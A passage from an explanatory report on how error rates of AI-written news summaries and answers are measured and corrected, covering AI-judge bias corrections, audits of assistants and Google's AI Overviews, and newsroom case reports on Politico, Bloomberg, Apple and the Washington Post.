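This gives (5.9 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 5%. The correction matters most when faults are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items are faulty, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about half of the reported faults are not real.

The catch rate and false-alarm rate usually come from a sample that people have also checked, and errors in that sample carry over into the corrected figure. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether it would be better to use the human judgements alone. They tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based only on the same number of human votes. On another benchmark,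 AlpacaEval, one judge was accurate enough.

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the same human checks more efficiently. It takes the checker's rejection rate across all items and subtracts the checker's average overcount in the human-checked sample. Suppose the checker rejects 5.9% of a million summaries. In a random sample of 1,000, it rejects 62, while people find 52 faulty. The overcount is 10 in 1,000, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 4.9%. The method makes no assumptions about how the checker works, and a poor checker widens the confidence interval without biasing the estimate.

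A tuned version gives a less reliable checker less weight. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable weight makes the result at least as precise as human checks alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the untuned method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Its formulas give the following margins for the example checker, assuming it has judged so many items that only the 1,000 human checks limit precision.

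| Method | Margin of error, in points | Human checks needed for the same margin without the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | 1.35 | 1,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.30 | 1,090 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.05 | 1,640 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.94 | 2,090 |

In this case, the best method halves the human work, which is useful but far from replacing it.

Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if the human-checked sample is old. Suppose the error rate has doubled to 10% since the sample was checked, while the checker's catch and false-alarm rates are unchanged. The checker now rejects 9.8% of items. Subtracting the old average overcount of 0.9 points gives an estimate of 8.9%, which is too low, whereas Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and preferred Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

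But a new model may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40% as the error rate doubles, the checker will reject only 5.8% of items. The Rogan–Gladen formula, used with the old catch rate, then gives an estimated error rate of 4.9%, so the publisher will think the new model is slightly better than the old one even though it makes twice as many errors.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this kind. He compared two models' answers to biology questions, using an AI judge's accuracy on one model's answers to correct its scores for both. The corrected scores put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because the correction formula divides by it. If the difference is 0.1, a one-point error in the reported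 rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. For one judge in the biology test, the difference was about 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's.

After a model update, the safest course is to have people check a fresh random sample of the new output and recalculate the correction from that. At four minutes an item, 1,000 checks take one person nearly ten working days, or ten people one day.

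## Error rates measured in deployed systems

Outside auditors can rarely draw a random sample of what a search engine or a phone shows people, so they choose their own questions, send them to the system and grade the answers. The error rate they publish therefore depends on the questions, the graders and the grading standard as well as on the system.

### How journalists graded answers about the news

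In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers, and the BBC and EBU published the results that October in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. (Extra questions on local topics bring the total to about 3,100, but the main percentages leave them out.)

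The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, often because the cited page did not contain the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. In total, 81% of the answers had at least a minor issue.

Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Nearly all of the gap between Gemini and the others came from sourcing. When only accuracy issues are counted, the rates for all four assistants were between 18% and 22%.

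Some of the errors were basic. In late May, more than five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer that identified him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

The measured error rate depended heavily on which questions the broadcasters asked. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The six questions with the lowest rates all had rates of 18% or less.

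The broadcasters also began each question with a request to use their own reporting where possible. Their journalists knew this material, so they were well qualified to judge the answers. But few people ask for news this way, and an assistant that could not find a suitable article from the named broadcaster may have cited a poor one.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own answers across the two rounds. The share with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent random samples, the margin of error on this 14-point drop would be about 8 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop within the margin of error. The BBC used business or paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which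 probably made the measured improvement smaller. It also changed some definitions and methods between rounds, so the exact size of the drop means little.

### Correct answers that their sources do not support

The start-up Oumi used a much narrower standard when it tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. Its 4,326 searches came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test AI models. Oumi found 85% of the answers correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

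Google's answers became more accurate over the same period, but the share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 37% to 56%, making them harder for readers to confirm. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited fell from about 54% to about 40%.

In one of the wrong answers, Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the right year is 1986. The answer cited a Facebook post that did not mention the opening, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader who followed Google's advice to double-check the response would not have learned the right year from these sources.

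Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. A mistake in the answer key can make a correct response look wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so people's everyday searches are probably easier. However, Oumi used the same test both times, so neither objection explains why ungrounded answers became more common.

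Google had also published a test in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The company said AI Overviews are more accurate than the model alone because they draw on search results first.

Another weakness is that Oumi did the judging with its own AI model, HallOumi, which compares a text with its sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to audit AI Overviews on health and compared its judgments with those of human coders on 100 statements. The coders judged 67 of the statements supported, while HallOumi judged only 54 supported. HallOumi caught 30 of the 33 unsupported statements (91%) but also rejected 16 of the 67 supported ones (24%).

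In Agnoli and colleagues' full audit, HallOumi rejected 53% of the statements it could check. Correcting for HallOumi's own errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula lowers this to 43%, which matches their corrected estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 55% because the correction relies on only 100 human checks.

If HallOumi made mistakes at the same rates on the trivia answers in Oumi's test as on medical advice, the true ungrounded share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 48%. That is a big assumption, because the two kinds of text differ. But a checker that was too strict in the same way both times would not by itself produce a rise.

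### Three measurements of the same product

Xu and colleagues also checked AI Overviews against their sources and found a far lower rate, with 11.0% of 98,020 separate claims lacking support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%.

A claim that the cited pages don't mention may well be true. For example, one AI Overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of the cited pages named. Claims that contradict their sources are more serious, and there was about one for every three answers. One answer said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

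| Audit of AI Overviews | Questions | What the rate counts | Checker | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions | Correct answers | HallOumi | 56% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Separate claims | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Health questions | Cited statements | HallOumi, corrected | 43% |

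Part of the difference comes from whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. AI Overviews in the study by Xu and colleagues made about 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, 78% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the same answers, so the real share is likely to be lower, but it could still be several times the per-claim rate.

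The questions also differed in topic and length. Trending searches were mostly about sport and entertainment, and most were a few words long. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, which averaged 44 words. Support was somewhat lower for the more complex questions.

The checkers may also matter. Xu and colleagues had two people review 100 of Grok's verdicts, and the reviewers agreed with 98. HallOumi's verdicts matched those of its human coders in 81 of 100 cases. The researchers also treated unreadable pages differently. Xu and colleagues left out social media pages, so a claim supported only by a YouTube video could count as unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues set a statement aside if the page that might have supported it was unavailable.

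Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well supported answers were and how accurate they were. They graded the answers against lists of points that doctors had written for each question. Answers that cited no sources earned 40% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and answers with sources earned 39%. An automated checker that only compares text with its sources would therefore be a poor way to identify medically sound health answers.

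### Missing warnings and invented details

The doctors' lists also show how much an answer can leave out without saying anything false. AI Overviews earned 54% of the points for accuracy and 22% of those for completeness, and 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content. The lists were written for chatbots, which can give longer answers, so some of the low completeness score reflects AI Overviews' short format.

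Outright errors were also more common than a general check suggested. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, checked 861 answers for any factually incorrect information and passed 93% of them. For 2,065 answers, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to look for, and 22% of the answers contained one. Some answers passed the general check but failed the specific one. Graders, whether human or machine, seem to find more errors when told what to look for.

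The answers did better in emergencies. For 413 questions that called for a referral, 95% of the AI Overviews directed the person to medical care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

In an earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) sent Google 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care on 8 and 9 April 2025, and 84% of them produced an AI Overview. Human coders rated 97% of the overviews highly relevant, but only 11% advised the reader to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which queries need such advice. Some queries, such as when babies start to smile, probably don't need it.

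The study's coders compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet, a passage taken from a web page, on the 322 results pages where Google showed both. They rated 33% of the pairs "inconsistent". This best-known figure from the study measures disagreement, not errors in AI Overviews, because either text could have been the wrong one. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" against "unsafe", occurred on only 1.8% of the pages, or about six. More often the two texts gave different numbers, for example for how long a symptom lasts.

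Hu and colleagues also found 157 AI Overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of results pages. The coders rated 16% of these as low in relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden answers were also more often inconsistent with the featured snippet. Whatever its criteria, Google hid worse answers on average than it showed.

A summary can also add something that its source left open. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the European non-profit tested the small model that Apple runs on its devices. The study had three separate samples, so no single sample size describes it:

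- In 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of the inventions followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third of the size, invented one 6% of the time.
- In 70,000 scenarios with an ambiguous pronoun, 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes.
- In 200 generated news stories, the summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white people, 64% for Black people and over 80% for Hispanic or Asian people.

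AI Forensics wrote the first two sets of texts to be ambiguous, so 15% is not an estimate for real notifications, most of which are less ambiguous. Outside researchers largely have to use artificial texts because the real summaries stay on people's phones.

Even full review could miss one fault in the news summaries. Each summary that mentions someone's ethnicity may be true and faithful to its story, so an editor who read only that summary would have no reason to reject it. The pattern appears only when someone counts such mentions across many summaries.

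### Right once and right every time

Most of these audits asked a system each question only once. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how much a single try can miss. They used 136 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each. They asked each of 18 models all 544 questions six times, without web search.

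The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right every time if it answered all four versions of a question four times each. For the same five models, this rate averaged 85.8%.

The size of the drop depends on how a model's errors are distributed. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 tries right for about 70% of the question sets. The actual figure was 92.4%, because most of its errors fell on the same few questions each time. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% on a single try to 63.0% for all 16, partly because Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures.

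Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions where its answers varied. A tester who asks each question once before release will see the consistent errors but may miss the intermittent ones. If a model gets a question wrong one time in six, the tester will probably see a correct answer and pass it, and about one in six users who ask it will then get a wrong answer.

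The exact figures do not apply to news summaries, because 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong. On questions without images, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries for 83% to 97% of the sets.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on questions important to democracy.

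Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. Some answers presented an old policy or figure as current, or applied the rule for one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent. Asking the same 22 questions every day is a good test of how stable their answers are, but 22 questions are too few to estimate an error rate for everything else people ask.

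### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The 9% error rate for AI Overviews counts only false answers, while the 45% rate for the assistants in the BBC/EBU study also counts bad sourcing and missing context. On accuracy alone, the assistants' rate is 20%. If ungrounded answers also count as failures, the February rate for AI Overviews is about 60%. Which of the two has the lower error rate therefore depends on the standard used, and they were also tested on different questions.

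A test of chatbots on foreign propaganda shows how much an error rate can depend on the standard used to judge the same answers. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Half of the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the false story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots in July 2026.

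*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a test in which NPR staff checked whether each of 180 chatbot responses opened with a correct answer, analysed the claim accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters did all three. Another 12 responses (7%) failed to challenge the false story, and the rest were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as a magazine's reporting and did not question it until the sixth paragraph. Counting the muddled responses as errors raises the error rate from 7% to about 25%.

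The language of a question may also affect the answer, and NPR asked all of its questions in English. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. In a separate audit by NewsGuard, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered a similar question in Mandarin by citing Russian state media for the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed.

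Many of the best-known figures also describe models that companies have since replaced. The BBC/EBU study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. Hu and colleagues collected their answers in April 2025, and Oumi's later round used Gemini 3, which is also out of date. Apple announced newer models four months after AI Forensics published its results. The figures from Agnoli and colleagues, NPR, Full Fact and Kelly and colleagues are better evidence about current products because they date from the second half of 2026.

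Repeating the same test, as the BBC and Oumi did, is the fairest way to measure progress, but a test becomes less reliable once it is published. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If NPR ran the same 30 questions again, the results would improve even if the systems were no better on other questions.

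### Comparison with search results and human reporters

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how readers would have fared otherwise. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results. NPR did compare chatbots with search results, using the first page of links from four search engines. A page failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood. Of 120 pages, 18 (15%) failed, about twice the chatbots' rate.

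The AI summaries above the links did worse than both. They debunked most of the false stories but left them unchallenged more often than the links did. This average covers only 62 summaries and combines products that performed very differently. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the story. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR's results are therefore a reason to be wary of Bing's summaries on such topics, but not evidence that summaries in general are worse than links.

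Google called the questions "rare" and said many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links. NPR also graded ordinary search leniently. It passed a page of results if one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, even if every other link repeated it.

*Humanity's First Exam* allows a more direct comparison between people and models, since both answered the same kind of question without tools. A single person got 90.8% of the 136 original questions right, and the five best models got 96–98% of the full set right on one try. The researchers had removed any question that fewer than three out of four people could solve, which favoured people. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects.

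The best-known evidence on errors in journalism itself comes from the researcher Scott Maier, who asked people cited in newspaper stories to check those stories for errors. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories from 14 newspapers, according to results published in 2005.

Maier's figure is higher than the 45% in the BBC/EBU study, but it does not show that AI assistants are more accurate than reporters. The people Maier surveyed had first-hand knowledge of the events, so they could spot a wrong job title or a misunderstood remark that an outside journalist would miss. They could also object to a story's emphasis. A newspaper story usually contains more facts than a chatbot's answer, so more of them can be wrong. Maier's figure does show that human-written news contains errors, so it would be unreasonable to demand zero errors from AI summaries of it.

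Reporters' errors and AI errors also add up, because even a faithful summary repeats the mistakes in its article. To compare the two fairly, researchers would ask the people in a story to check both the article and its AI summary, then count the errors that appear only in the summary.

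## Case reports on shared and personalised summaries

Unlike error rates, news reports about particular products often show what happens after someone finds an error, such as whether the company fixes it and whether the people who read it ever learn the truth. Most of these reports concern products that went wrong, so they are better evidence of how errors come to light than of how common errors are.

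### Politico's live summaries

In August 2024, the American news site Politico published AI-written summaries of the Democratic National Convention while it was still going on, and it did the same during that year's vice-presidential debate. A labour arbitrator later found that these summaries had appeared at the top of the home page without human editing. They contained factual errors, lacked context and broke Politico's own style rules, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). (NewsGuild is a journalists' union, unrelated to the ratings company NewsGuard.)

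Roush (2025), in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*, reports that before the hearing the union alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the style rules forbid, and misattributed political actions. The union also complained that Politico had quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual correction procedure. After the ruling, the union wrote that Politico had not corrected the summaries at all. Both accounts may be right, because deleting a false sentence does not tell people who have already read it that it was wrong.

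Editors had some control over the live tool, LETO, but it updated its text so quickly that they could barely keep up, according to MediaPost, which drew on the journalism site Nieman Lab. If an editor needs four minutes to check each version and the tool produces one every two minutes, the editor will miss 15 of the 30 versions produced in an hour. Publishing a new version every five minutes instead would have let one editor read them all, and a reader following a convention speech would hardly have noticed the difference.

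### Politico's reports for individual subscribers

Politico's second AI product wrote a separate text for each customer. A subscriber to Politico Pro, its expensive service for lobbyists and other policy professionals, could type in a topic and receive a report of about 500 words, with a headline and citations to articles by Politico's journalists. Loeffler, the executive in charge, promised in a memo to staff, *POLITICO announces partnership with Capitol AI*, that the tool would do in seconds what took subscribers hours or days. The tool went live in March 2025.

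*Reimagining policy research with AI*, a marketing page from the supplier, Capitol AI, puts the marginal cost of a report at $0 and promises custom reports without extra staff. That figure can't include an editor's time. Even a four-minute check would add about $2, and a 500-word report with citations would take longer to check. Politico Pro's subscribers could probably afford that, but they would no longer get their reports in seconds.

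Politico's journalists tested the tool with their own prompts. Tani (2025) reports in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* that one of them asked what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool answered that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and that the plumbers supported a bill to cut taxes on tips. Few subscribers would ask about groups like these, so the test is weak evidence of the tool's usual error rate. But someone who gets the name of a real group slightly wrong could receive an equally convincing report.

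Another report referred to "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", although the US Supreme Court had already overturned that abortion ruling in 2022. Politico itself had broken the news of the decision months in advance. The tool drew on an archive of more than a million documents, so it may have summarised an article from before the decision. If so, the sentence matched its source but was badly wrong, and an automated checker that only compared the two would have passed it.

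Politico said that a customisable summary was the feature its subscribers requested most, that they were "thrilled with the early results" and that the product was still in public beta. Its product team corrected some of the errors the newsroom reported, including the one about Roe v. Wade.

Asked at the arbitration hearing in July 2025 whether he would publish some of the flawed reports as articles, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz said no. But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" and was not subject to its standards, because product and engineering staff had built it and journalists did not review its output (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*).

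This argument has some merit. Politico's leaders compared the report builder to a search engine, and nobody expects an editor to approve each page of a newspaper's search results. But if the lack of review itself justifies a lower standard, a publisher can exempt any text from its usual standard by not reviewing it.

Politico also marketed the reports as more finished than search results. On an undated sales page, *POLITICO’s Policy Intelligence Assistant*, POLITICO Pro calls them "stakeholder-ready at generation" and tells customers to "feel confident" that they are built from accurate information. The page does say that the reports mark AI-generated text and link to sources for each paragraph. It also invites subscribers to share reports as PDFs. A personalised report can therefore reach other readers, and if Politico later fixes the tool, any errors will remain in the copies already shared.

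### The ruling against Politico

The case reached an arbitrator because Politico's journalists had a contract with rules about AI. They ratified it in 2024 through their union branch, the PEN Guild. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

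The union filed its first grievances in August 2024, the month of the convention. On 26 November 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products by giving no notice and leaving out human oversight. He wrote that AI wins if speed is the goal, but that the tools as Politico used them "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", meaning accuracy and reliability. He also called some of the report builder's material "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*.

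*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) includes the full response to staff from Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris. They said they respected the decision and would honour the contract, but they did not discuss the errors. Most of their statement was about competition from new AI products and from Google, Apple and Meta, and they promised that Politico would not be "left behind".

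In May 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and never to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. By then the report builder had been running for about 14 months, nearly six of them after the ruling.

The arbitrator was interpreting one company's contract, so his decision does not set an accuracy standard for other publishers. But it shows that a promise of human oversight can have consequences when someone has the right to enforce it. Politico's readers had no such right, and its subscribers could only cancel.

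### Bloomberg's corrected summaries

Early in 2025, Bloomberg began putting AI-written bullet points at the top of its articles. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of these shared summaries, according to a New York Times story quoted in Siegler's *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*. One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong time for a broader tariff action.

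The Washington Times (2025) found that Bloomberg had removed the summaries from at least 20 articles after publication. One summary, of an article about the sale of steel mills, had wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans.

Bloomberg replied that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that "currently 99 percent" of the AI summaries meet its editorial standards. That rate implies far more failures than the corrections account for. If Bloomberg published 1,000 AI summaries a day, a 1% failure rate would mean ten failures a day, adding up to three dozen in less than four days and hundreds by late March.

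Some of the missing failures may have been matters of style that needed no correction, and journalists may have removed others before publication. Three dozen is also a minimum. But part of the gap is probably errors that nobody reported or fixed, even though the summaries appeared directly above the articles that contradicted them.

Bloomberg also said that its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, before and after publication. But *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they could not stop the tool from publishing errors. The two claims are easier to reconcile if "control" means permission to remove a summary, because a reporter can have that permission and still not see the summary until readers do.

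Bloomberg could have had people review every summary. At four minutes each, 1,000 summaries would take about ten people a day to check, and 3,000 would take about 29. The checks would not have had to delay the news, because Bloomberg could publish an article immediately and add the bullet points after someone had read them. Siegler, an investor and writer, suggested making the summaries smaller and optional, arguing that such a prominent feature should not be released so widely if it fails even 1% of the time.

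### An editor with minutes per story

A publisher can have a person approve every item and still leave that person too little time to check it. In January 2025, the business news site Quartz published 22 articles in one day under the name "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", according to a count by Riley MacLeod of the site Aftermath, quoted in *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz* (Roush, 2025). The articles covered company earnings, Reddit communities that had banned links to Twitter, and a legal settlement involving the Sackler family. Until the day before, the AI-written articles seem to have been only summaries of earnings reports.

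One editor handling all 22 in a seven-hour day would have about 19 minutes for each, or a little over eight minutes at 50 a day. That is about twice the four minutes allowed for comparing a summary with its article, but a news story may draw on several sources, and the editor also has to choose the topic, fix the draft and write a headline.

When an editor checks summaries, the variety of subjects matters as much as the number of summaries. Most earnings reports contain the same few kinds of figures, and an editor soon learns where to find them. A legal settlement and a dispute on Reddit have little in common, so checking one does not make it faster to check the other.

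Nick Lichtenberg, a reporter at Fortune magazine, uploads a press release or an analyst's note to an AI tool, then edits the draft and publishes it, according to a Wall Street Journal profile quoted in *This Fortune journalist is cranking out content using AI* (Roush, 2026). This should make checking easier, because he picks the source himself and can know what the draft ought to say before he reads it. In six months he produced more stories than any colleague did in a year. His pace alone does not show that he checks badly, and a fair test would compare his correction rate with those of his colleagues.

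Keeping texts short does not solve the problem of review. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write "cheats", its name for 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. Most people can read 150 words in under a minute, but finding each claim in the original story takes longer, and an editor in a hurry can skip that step without anyone noticing.

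### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's summaries had contained at least one serious error before the false line about Luigi Mangione. In November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts falsely stated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested. After the Mangione error in December, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to disable the feature, and Britain's National Union of Journalists also wanted it removed.

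In early January 2025, the BBC complained about two more summaries. One named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts championship hours before the event took place, and the other said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*.

Apple had so far relied on making the summaries optional and describing them as a beta feature. It now promised an update to "further clarify" when text was a summary by its software, and asked users to report unexpected summaries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion*. Several commenters pointed out that the headlines would be just as false with a disclaimer.

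Apple said at first that it had no plans to suspend the summaries. About a week later, it announced that its next software update would turn them off for all news and entertainment apps. The same software kept summarising the news on people's phones for the roughly two months between the Netanyahu error and the suspension.

The suspension prevented further errors but could not correct those users had already seen. Apple does not record what its on-device model writes, so it could not identify the people who had seen the Mangione line and tell them it was false. The BBC could publish a story about the error, but it could not know which of its app's users had seen the line.

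The summaries for news apps returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica described the changes during testing, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Users could now turn on alert summaries separately for news and entertainment apps, communication and social apps, and all other apps. Anyone who turned them on for news and entertainment apps saw a red warning that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". Each news summary also carried an origin label.

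This arrangement lets people keep summaries of a noisy group chat without accepting them for the news. However, the red warning appears when someone turns the feature on, perhaps months before the first serious error, and the label on each summary contains no such warning.

The summaries may also have become more accurate. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel writes that he used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps, but could not recall any since the feature returned. If that period was eight weeks and his old rate had continued, the chance of noticing none would be about 1 in 3,000, so something had probably changed for him. By the rule of three, though, eight weeks without a noticed error would still be compatible with an average of up to about three every eight weeks. He was also relying on memory,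 and could count only the errors he spotted.

Christoffel found no reports of new controversy in the first month either, although more people now had phones that could run the feature. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than his own experience. The Mangione line became news because somebody recognised it as false, took a screenshot and got it to the BBC. A wrong date or number in a local story would probably have gone no further than the phone's owner.

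Apple still offers news summaries, but it has replaced the models behind its AI features since autumn 2025, so impressions from that time are not a reliable guide to the current error rate.

### The Washington Post's personal podcast

The Washington Post had evidence of serious problems before it launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its app on 10 December 2025. The podcast picks about four top stories based on a user's reading and listening history. Two artificial hosts then discuss each story for less than two minutes, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Listeners can choose the topics, the voices and a length of four to eight minutes.

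The company used several partial controls. Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product, told NPR that one language model turns each article into a short script and a second checks the script for accuracy. The product team also built an algorithm that scores factual accuracy, attribution, tone and how engaging the programme is. People tested the scripts in three rounds and failed between 68% and 84% of them in each round.

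Those figures probably overstate the share of bad scripts, because the Post told testers to fail doubtful ones. Even if half of the failures were precautionary, 34% to 42% of the scripts would still have been unfit to publish.

A script with several stories is also more likely to contain a fault than a single story is. If each tested script contained four stories and the faults were independent, a failure rate of 68% per script would mean that about 25% of the stories were faulty, and a rate of 84% would mean about 37%. Either figure would alarm an editor, but the Post could have dropped the faulty stories and kept the rest of the programme.

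Semafor reports that the internal review found further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to improve the scripts much "without introducing more risk". The product review team still recommended going ahead. It planned to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and to label the podcast as a work in progress that could contain errors.

Washington Post staff found errors in the newspaper's AI-generated podcasts less than 48 hours after the launch. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that some were only mispronunciations, but others were invented or misattributed quotes, or commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. The head of standards, Karen Pensiero, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". Another editor wrote that the Post should withdraw the tool immediately.

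Invented quotes are among the easier faults to catch automatically. A simple program can search the article for the exact wording of each quote in a script and reject the script if any quote is missing. It would also reject some harmless changes, such as a shortened quote, and it would miss a real quote attributed to the wrong person. Finding commentary that misrepresents the paper's position is much harder, because the program would have to judge how listeners will understand the hosts.

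The Post defended the release as normal product development. Its spokesperson said products go through research, design and a beta version, and launch fully only if they succeed with customers. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the company planned to continue.

Kattleman told Digiday that the Post would judge success by how often listeners returned and how much they engaged. A listener who believes an invented quote has no reason to stop listening, so the podcast could do well on both measures without becoming accurate. A beta test can be a reasonable way to learn how people use a product and to find problems that appear only with real users, but this one included every registered app user who pressed play, many of whom presumably wanted the news rather than to test a product.

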